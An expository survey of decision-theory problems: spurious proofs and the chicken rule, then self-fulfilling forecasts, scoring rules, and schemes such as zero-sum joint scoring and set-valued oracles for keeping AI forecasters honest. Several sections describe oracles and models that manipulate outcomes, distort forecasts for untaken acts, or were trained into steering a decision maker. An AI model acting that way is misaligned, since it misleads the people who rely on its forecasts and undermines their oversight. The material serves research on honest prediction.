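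No part of this agent is malicious, and it considers every proof. The exhaustive search limits the example's value as a warning about real programs, because a program with limited time might never find the proof against crossing and so might cross.

An opponent in a game might also plant a proof where the agent will find it. Suppose the agent and its opponent are programs that can read each other's code, and the agent uses shortcuts to search for proofs, as a chess program does to search for moves. The opponent's programmer could include a sentence that contains the ingredients of its own proof, so that an agent studying the code quickly proves "if I do not take action 1, I lose 1,000". The person who proposed this idea, in the discussion that led to cousin_it's example, called it speculative. A sceptic replied that a proof about how the agent acts after reading that same proof must be longer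 than anything the agent could read. cousin_it's searcher answers that objection, at least for agents that first check any proof they are given. The proposer did not know how to fool an agent that checks every proof up to a fixed length.

### Acting against any proof of one's own action

The best-known repair is the chicken rule, which Demski applied to the trading program that receives the blackmail e-mail. Nesov worked it out in 2011. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds an agent around the rule:

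1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds an amount such that PA proves "if I take this action, I get this amount". If there is no such amount for some action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest amount.

The first step is known as "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it cannot prove that the agent will avoid any action, and the first step should never take effect.

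This is enough to remove the spurious proof for action 1. In cousin_it's world, X can be true only if the agent takes action 1, since anything else pays $10. A proof of X would therefore yield a proof that the agent does not take action 2. The chicken rule would then make the agent take action 2, and X would be false. If the proof system is sound, the searcher therefore cannot find a proof of X about such an agent.

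To follow the rule exactly, the agent has to know which statements PA does *not* prove, and no ordinary program can always find that out. Slepnev's agent therefore consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that settles such questions. Soares and Fallenstein find this acceptable because they want to define the best choice, not provide a practical algorithm. A program with limited time can get weaker protection by spending as long searching for proofs that it will avoid an action as it spends searching for proofs of the action's payoff. Then no proof that it will avoid the action can be shorter than the payoff proof it ends up using.

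Slepnev's agent also gives up whenever PA cannot prove what utility an action yields. According to the comments on the post, this often happens in games between players in different positions, so the repair is least reliable in those games. Planted proofs are also most worrying there, because the opponents may themselves be searching for proofs about the agent.

In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version tells the agent to take any action it assigns probability zero, but in one leading framework this might only raise the probability to something infinitely small.

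*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only when it is about to choose it. Someone with access to the agent's brain scans could show that it was about to take the $5. A rule that responds only to proofs would not respond to the scan, even though the scan is excellent evidence. A rule that also responded to strong evidence would make the agent turn down the $10 whenever a scan suggested it was about to take the $10.

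Finally, the rule protects only agents that follow it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that the program does not output "Med", and a false condition implies anything, so PA also proves that "Med" would lead to the best outcome. If we used a proof search to find the program's best option, it might therefore return "Med". An adviser that reasoned this way could be badly wrong about a simpler agent's choices even if it was right about its own.

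### Choosing the order of the search

The accidental failure seems to come from searching in the wrong order, so a designer might look for a better one. Benson-Tilsen's October 2014 MIRI report shows how the order matters. For each action, the agent goes through a list of amounts, asks an oracle whether PA proves that the action yields each amount, and stops at the first "yes". It then takes the action for which it found the highest amount.

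Suppose the world again pays $5 for action 1 and $10 for action 2. The agent's list starts with $5 for action 1 and with $0 for action 2, and the agent knows this. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that I take action 1.
2. Then PA proves that I do not take action 2, so it proves "if I take action 2, I get $0".
3. Since $0 comes first on my list for action 2, I accept that amount and never reach $10.
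4. I compare $5 with $0 and take action 1.
5. So if PA proves that I take action 1, I do take it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

The third step depends on the agent knowing its own search order, which lets it infer "I find this proof first" from "there is a proof". If the step always worked, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes action 2, and PA would be inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen gives a general method for predicting what such an agent does. With the two actions here, it reduces to a simple condition. The agent wrongly takes action 1 if its first amount for action 2 is less than $5 and also less than its first amount for action 1. Otherwise it takes action 2. Some examples:

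| First amount on the list for action 1 | First amount on the list for action 2 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | Action 1 |
| $0 | $1 | Action 2 |
| $5 | $7 | Action 2 |
| Infinity | Infinity | Action 2 |

In the second row, the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. It proves that it will not take action 1 and concludes from this that action 1 pays $0.

A designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance needs a search order that works in every world. Benson-Tilsen proves that the list of payoffs for each action must therefore start with infinity or an amount at least as large as any possible payoff. This requirement is another form of the chicken rule, because if PA proved that the agent would avoid some action, the agent would assign that action an infinite payoff and take it. Soares and Fallenstein's version of UDT has the same effect without a separate rule,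 because it looks for proofs about the best outcome first and works downwards.

Changing the order therefore does not avoid the drawbacks of playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen takes the result as "some small evidence" that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to limit its self-knowledge. The result covers only worlds in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action and PA can prove the payoff of each action. It does not cover the troll's bridge, because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

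### Hiding the agent's code from its own reasoning

Dmytry, a commenter on cousin_it's post, suggested a more direct remedy, in which the agent evaluates proofs without seeing its own source code. It treats its output as an unknown, x, and works out the payoff for each value of x. In the original example, the payoff is $5 if x = 1 and $10 otherwise. Statement X then becomes the claim that no value of x pays more than $5, which is false, so the searcher cannot find a valid proof of it.

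The repair works if somebody has already marked every place in the world where the agent's decision matters. Dmytry argued that Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the predictor is explicitly described as predicting *you*. But a predictor may contain an unlabeled copy of the agent's code in some other form. If the agent replaces its own action with x and leaves the copy unchanged, it holds the prediction fixed and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

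Dmytry replied that the agent could first search the world for hidden copies and replace each one with x. This is reasonable when the copies are easy to recognize, but in general finding them is the hard part. The comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* point out that anyone who can locate every instance of the agent has already solved the problem. An agent that proves things about its own code doesn't need a list of copies, because some proof will connect its output to the predictor's output however the predictor stores the code. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar way of hiding the code and agrees that it would evaluate actions correctly. He sets it aside because the aim is to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction.

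### Small random errors

Dmytry also suggested that the agent assume a tiny chance of doing something other than what it decides. Every action would then be possible, so PA could not prove that the agent won't take a particular action, and the agent could use conditional probabilities instead of logical implications.

cousin_it's objection is that this brings back the problem of finding copies. In Newcomb's problem, both the agent and the predictor's model of it would make random errors. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of choosing at random, so that 0.5 percent of choices differ from what the program normally does. The payoffs below are a calculation for this case and do not come from the discussion:

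| Errors | The program normally takes | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by agent and model | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Independent | Both boxes | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Independent | One box | $995,000 | $996,000 |

If the errors are independent, an unusual choice by the agent is no evidence that the model made the same choice. Taking both boxes then always looks $1,000 better, and the agent behaves like a CDT agent. To get the right answer, it has to assume that the errors always occur together, so it must be told in advance where its copies are. A commenter on the 2011 post tried to avoid this by using the errors only inside proofs and letting their probability shrink towards zero. Slepnev thought this would also fail unless the errors were shared.

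Errors can also mislead an agent that has no copies. In the cosmic-ray case, the EDT agent takes $1 instead of $100 because only an error would make her take the $100. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* also concludes that uncertainty does not help much. It argues that an agent should not judge an option by what would have to be true for the agent to choose it.

### Judging a proof by its length

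The agent could instead use ordinary implications but distrust those with suspicious proofs. "If I take action 2, I get $0" is suspicious if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that the agent does not take action 2. A commenter proposed such a test in 2011. Slepnev answered that he could defeat it by adjusting the proof system to make some proofs longer than others, which would lead the agent into the same kind of trap. A guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on details of the proof system that are unrelated to the choice.

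Scott Garrabrant later made a related conjecture, roughly that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B would really happen if A were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where this gives the wrong answer. In that world, an agent that follows the chicken rule gets 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and gets 5 for the alternative.

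PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the agent will not take action 1, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take action 1. PA can prove that the agent would take action 1 only for this reason, so it proves that action 1 leads to a payoff of 0, and no proof of any length shows the opposite. By Garrabrant's test, the agent is right to settle for 5. But PA is consistent, so action 1 would have paid 10.

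## Forecasts that come true because they are believed

A newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, and its readers consider the figure when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If it prints 10 percent, most of them leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 10 percent. If it prints 90 percent, many of them rush to withdraw, and the chance is 90 percent. Like a spurious proof, each forecast is correct because people act on it, so a truthful adversary who wanted the bank to fail would print 90 percent.

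The example comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, who describe the readers' reaction with the formula

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Here p is the published probability of a run, and f(p) is the chance of a run once readers have seen p. A self-confirming answer is a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, so f(p) = p. Such a value of p is a fixed point of f.

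| Published probability | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |

The formula has a third self-confirming forecast at 60 percent, but it is unstable. If the newspaper kept revising its forecast to match the chance that resulted, a forecast that started at 59 percent would fall to 10 percent, and one that started at 61 percent would rise to 90 percent.

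At least one self-confirming forecast exists if a small change in the forecast never makes the chance of the outcome jump. The chance of a run cannot be below 0 when the forecast is 0 or above 1 when the forecast is 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that economists proved a result of this kind in 1954, during a long debate about whether anyone can publicly predict social events.

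### Accurate answers in strange places

A self-confirming answer can be far from what would have happened without a forecast. In one thought experiment, a rich donor has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks you to predict how much he will give. Whatever you say, he replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than you predicted. The only accurate prediction is £0, since he cannot go any lower, and if you make it you get nothing. If he adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect either result, and both would be the same if he changed your figure by a penny instead of £1.

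If the more generous donor also gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999, no prediction can be accurate, because the amount he gives no longer varies continuously with the prediction.

An honest forecaster who must give the first donor an exact figure therefore costs you a million pounds, whereas one who said "£1,000,000" would be wrong by only £1. Allowing an error of £1 does not remove the danger, because every figure from £0 to £2,000,000 is then accurate enough, and a truthful adversary may pick any of them.

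Few donors behave like this, because a forecast barely affects most people's reasons for giving what they do. A forecast has more influence when it suggests something new to do. Suppose the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks a predictor for next year's profit and is told it will be zero. She may conclude that a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast correct. If she is told ten million dollars, she may look for the one project that could earn that much and put all the company's resources into it.

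A numerical example shows that self-confirming answers can also differ in how much they tell the listener. An oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions, announces a number x between −5 and 5. A number y then appears, with an average f(x) and a standard deviation g(x) that both depend on the announcement. The oracle loses the square of the difference between x and y, so its expected loss is

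(x − f(x))² + g(x)²

The two self-confirming answers are −2 and 4. In both cases the mean of y equals the forecast, but the standard deviation of y is 1 after the first answer and 4 after the second, so the expected losses are 1 and 16.

Different oracles settle on different forecasts. One that ignored its own influence and reported the average of all past outcomes settled on 4 in 69.3 percent of 1,000 simulated runs. In the rest it got stuck at −5, the lowest number it could announce, with a loss of 9. It never settled on −2, because a small change in the forecast there moves the outcome twice as far.

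A second oracle tried 101 possible announcements and chose 2.5, which had the lowest loss. The example's designer had set the loss there to zero to represent an answer that tricks the listener or hacks the system. Otherwise, the lowest loss would have been 0.25, at −2.5. That answer is not self-confirming either, since announcing −2.5 makes y equal −3. An oracle limited to whole numbers could not choose 2.5 and chose −2 or −3 about equally often.

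### Scoring rules as penalties for inaccuracy

The lying penalty λ is the same for every false message, but a forecast of 70 percent is not simply true or false, so its penalty should grow with its inaccuracy. A scoring rule sets this penalty by comparing the forecast with what happens. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot influence the event gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes.

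A common example is the quadratic rule. If the forecast is p, the forecaster loses (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't. If the event's real probability is q, her expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures her inaccuracy. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when q is one half. A forecaster without influence can only reduce the first term, so she reports q. If her forecast changes q, she can also reduce the second term by pushing the event towards certainty.

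Oesterheld and colleagues do not work out what this would mean for the bank, but their formula gives these losses:

| Published probability | Resulting chance of a run | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100 percent has the lowest expected loss, so a forecaster who wants only a good score announces that a run is certain, even if she bears the bank no ill will. Her forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, and it harms the bank more than the worst self-confirming forecast would. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, she avoids claiming certainty because her loss is unlimited if something happens that she had called impossible. Her best forecast is then about 97 percent, which makes the chance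 of a run about 94 percent.

Having only one self-confirming forecast doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that forecast is 80 percent, and that the event's real chance rises by a fifth of a point for each point the forecast rises. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 90 percent, which makes the real chance 82 percent. The forecaster accepts an error of 8 points because the higher forecast makes the event slightly more predictable.

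For the quadratic rule and two outcomes, the best report satisfies a simple equation unless it is 0 or 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

The left side is the error, and f′(p) is the forecast's influence, the rate at which the outcome changes with the forecast. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that for any strictly proper rule that is smooth enough, if the reaction f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report has zero probability of being both self-confirming and strictly between 0 and 1.

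The same equation limits the error in the best report. If changing the forecast by one point never moves the outcome by more than L points, the error is at most L/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When L is one fifth, the best report is at most 10 percentage points from the truth. In simulations with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found errors that reached this bound whenever L was one half or less.

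They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly drawn linear reactions. The average straight-line distance between the probabilities in the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100. An error of that size could come, for example, from overstating one outcome by about 9 percentage points and understating each of the other four by about 2. These reactions were toy examples, so the figure is weak evidence of how large such errors would be in practice.

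With two outcomes, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose stakes rise exponentially with the forecast, but these are hard to use. If the influence is at most one half and the error must stay below one percentage point, a rule of this type has to penalize a small mistake near two thirds about 4,000 times as severely as the same mistake near one half. They prove that the stakes vary enormously under every rule this accurate. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, and when the influence is small, the smallest error that can be guaranteed grows at least in proportion to the influence.

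Even a nearly accurate forecaster would choose among the self-confirming answers. Under the exponential rule she prefers the highest probability, so she would publish 90 percent for the bank, and under that rule's mirror image she would publish 10 percent. Somebody who already knows bank runs are bad can pick the second rule, but that builds a preference about outcomes into what was supposed to be a measure of accuracy.

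Another approach is to have the forecaster ignore her influence on the outcome when she chooses a forecast. She treats the outcome of her previous forecast as fixed, chooses the forecast that fits it best, and repeats this until the forecast stops changing. If the forecasts settle, they settle on a self-confirming one, which she has not selected for its score. For the bank, the process leads to 10 percent from any starting point below 60 percent and to 90 percent from any starting point above it, so an adversary who can choose the first forecast can still determine which of the two she reaches.

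### Forecasts for each available act

Forecasts often affect outcomes because people base decisions on them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. No forecast for this patient is self-confirming, because a forecast above 70 percent leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20 percent, while a forecast of 70 percent or less leaves the risk at 90 percent. A forecaster with a quadratic penalty does best by reporting exactly 70 percent, because the patient then gets no extra care and the forecast is off by 20 percentage points, the smallest error possible.

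The obvious remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. The forecast with extra care assumes that the patient gets it, so influencing the hospital's decision cannot make that forecast false. An honest forecaster would report a 90 percent risk without the care and 20 percent with it, and the hospital would provide the care.

The hospital can check only the forecast for the treatment it chooses. Under the quadratic rule, an accurate forecast of 20 percent has an expected loss of 0.16 and an accurate forecast of 90 percent has an expected loss of 0.09, so the forecaster would rather be judged on the second. She accurately reports 90 percent without extra care and falsely reports a higher figure with it. The hospital therefore withholds the care, and nobody tests the false forecast.

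Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives a single forecaster the right incentives when the decision maker always takes the act with the highest forecast chance of success. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good. In one of their examples, which Hudson repeats, act A succeeds half the time and act B a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better.

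| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Act chosen | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | −0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | −0.56 |

The forecaster does better by making A look worse than it is, because the decision maker then chooses B, whose failure is easier to predict than A's coin toss. Replacing her with a market does not by itself solve the problem. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that trades on rejected options become void, so a trader loses no money by distorting their prices. Othman and Sandholm found that traders in such a market can always gain by exaggerating.

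Requiring the predictor to be honest would rule out the slander, but only if the requirement covers forecasts that nobody can check. A weaker rule, that events must never contradict a forecast, would let the predictor say anything about the act the agent doesn't take. The spurious proof's claim about the other actions met only a similarly weak standard.

One older remedy is to choose every act with some positive probability, so that any forecast may be tested, but the decision maker must then be willing to take even a disastrous act occasionally. The other is to let the forecaster choose the act and pay her in proportion to the resulting utility, but somebody then has to write down the decision maker's utility function, a step that a symmetric rule was meant to avoid.

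### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and pays each of them only for doing better than the others. If s(pᵢ) is forecaster i's ordinary score for the act taken, her joint score is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − [the average of s(pⱼ) over all the other forecasters j]

The forecasters' joint scores add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the decision towards a more predictable act, her own score improves, but so do her rivals' scores, so her joint score does not rise. Once the act is settled, she can't affect her rivals' scores, so she does best by being accurate about it.

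The decision maker also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version, she takes the most favourable forecast for each act and then chooses the act that looks best. Suppose Ann and Bob both know the true probabilities in the example above, and Bob reports them honestly. Ann's expected joint scores, which follow from Hudson's formula, are:

| Ann's report | Act chosen | Ann's expected joint score |
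|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0 |
| Understates A at 20% | A | −0.22 |
| Overstates B at 60% | B | −0.25 |

If both understate A at 20 percent, the decision maker chooses B and both score zero. But either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is always an equilibrium, and that the decision maker chooses the best act in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must have the zero-sum form.

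The forecasts for acts not taken may still be wrong. Competition limits the worst errors, because a rival forecaster could make an untaken act look attractive and profit from another's mistake about it, but small errors can remain. A decision maker who wants accurate forecasts for several acts can randomize among those she finds acceptable, without risking a disastrous one.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. The second assumption matters most against an adversary. In the table, Ann gets the decision maker to choose B by overstating it, and loses 0.25 points. If she values that mistake more than the points, she will still do it, just as a sender with a finite λ lies when the gain is large enough. Bob's honest report would at least reveal that he and Ann disagree.

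Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight acts and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined how likely each outcome was after each act, and a simulated decision maker usually chose the acts that looked best according to the forecasts. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing her choice. Models trained with an ordinary score became the most accurate about the acts she took, because they steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy over all the acts rose and then fell sharply, and her utility stopped improving. With models trained on zero-sum scores, both accuracy and utility kept rising.

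In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. One zero-sum method, which compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model, removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training that only took away the reward for influence. This is encouraging, but in both experiments the competing forecasts came from two versions of a single model, which had little opportunity to differ in the information they used. Hudson says future work should loosen the assumption of shared information.

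A decision maker can also go wrong by misusing honest forecasts for each act. *Futarchy* means making decisions with markets in conditional forecasts, and *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* objects that such markets reveal probabilistic relationships instead of causal ones. A company's share price might be high in the cases where it fires its chief executive, even if the firing didn't cause the high price. The homeowner with the XOR letter has the same problem. If she chose by conditional forecasts, as an EDT agent does, she would pay even though the forecasts were perfectly honest.

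### A range instead of a number

A forecaster can also deal with a forecast's influence by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. In the example with answers between −5 and 5, each of one oracle's answers had a one-in-ten chance of being erased and announced as zero, and the oracle was scored only when this happened. It soon learned to report 1, the average outcome when the announcement is zero, and had no incentive to find the trap at 2.5. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because the person who asked will read it. In the donor's case, the answer would be £1,000,000 and announcing it would be almost harmless, but for a bank whose depositors react strongly, an answer of this kind could be badly wrong.

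Heitzig accepts the influence and tries to remove the oracle's choice among self-confirming answers. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a rule laid down in advance determines which set. Let f(C) now be the chance of the event if the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅), the reaction to the empty set, be the chance if it gives no answer. Call this last chance the baseline. The oracle must report a set for which

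C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including the empty set }

A reader can narrow the reported set and act on the smaller one, and the resulting chance will still be in the reported set. The equation also rules out extra numbers, because each number in the reported set must be the chance that results when a reader narrows the set in some way and acts on it.

Several sets may satisfy the equation, and the oracle reports the one contained in all the others. We can see why this set exists by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding the reactions to every subset of the set so far. The first step adds the baseline, and the next adds the chance that results from announcing the baseline. A larger set has more subsets, so the process only adds numbers. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a process has a smallest set at which it can stop, called the least fixed point. If the forecast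 has no influence, that set contains only the ordinary forecast.

The answer is easier to use if the oracle may report only an unbroken range. Heitzig shows that the least fixed point then runs from the baseline to the self-confirming answer that someone would reach by announcing the baseline and repeatedly correcting it. This requires two assumptions:

1. The chance of the event changes smoothly with a single announced number, without jumps, and never falls when that number rises.
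2. Announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those that the single numbers in the range would produce.

The bank-run formula satisfies the first assumption, apart from a negligible dip for forecasts below 0.7 percent. It doesn't specify a baseline or how readers react to a range, so both have to come from somewhere else. Suppose the second assumption holds and the chance of a run without any forecast is 30 percent. Announcing 30 percent would make it 24.6, announcing 24.6 would make it 19.5, and so on down to 10. The oracle therefore reports "10 to 30 percent". Other baselines give these ranges:

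| Baseline | Least fixed point | Range that also includes every self-confirming answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10–30% | 10–90% |
| 59% | 10–59% | 10–90% |
| 61% | 61–90% | 10–90% |
| 70% | 70–90% | 10–90% |

With a baseline of 30 percent, the oracle can no longer cause a panic by printing 90, but depositors learn only that the chance is between 10 and 30 percent. That is enough for someone who would withdraw at 50 percent to decide, but not for someone who would withdraw at 20. With a baseline of 59 percent, the range is too wide to help most depositors much.

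The last column shows a variant that Heitzig also proposes, which has to include every self-confirming answer as well as the baseline. This variant doesn't favour answers near the baseline, but it gives the bank's depositors almost no information. Somebody still has to choose between the two rules, although they can do so before anyone asks a question.

The second assumption is doubtful for a bank, since depositors who read "10 to 59 percent" may be more alarmed by the uncertainty than by any single figure in the range. Heitzig works through a similar case in which a company founder reads a forecast of her own success and ambiguity unsettles her. The baseline is 40 percent, and the self-confirming answers are 10, 80 and 90 percent. Without the restriction to unbroken ranges, the least fixed point consists of every value from 10 to about 26 percent and isolated points up to 40 percent. This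 set is still self-consistent but would be awkward to report.

The rule also depends on the oracle's estimates of how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because only the announced answer leads to an observable outcome. The baseline cannot be checked either, just like the forecast for a treatment the hospital does not choose, because once the oracle has published a range, nobody can find out how likely a run would have been without it. If the true baseline is 59 percent, an oracle that claims 61 percent changes its report from "10 to 59 percent" to "61 to 90 percent". An honesty constraint therefore has to cover the oracle's estimates as well as the range it announces.
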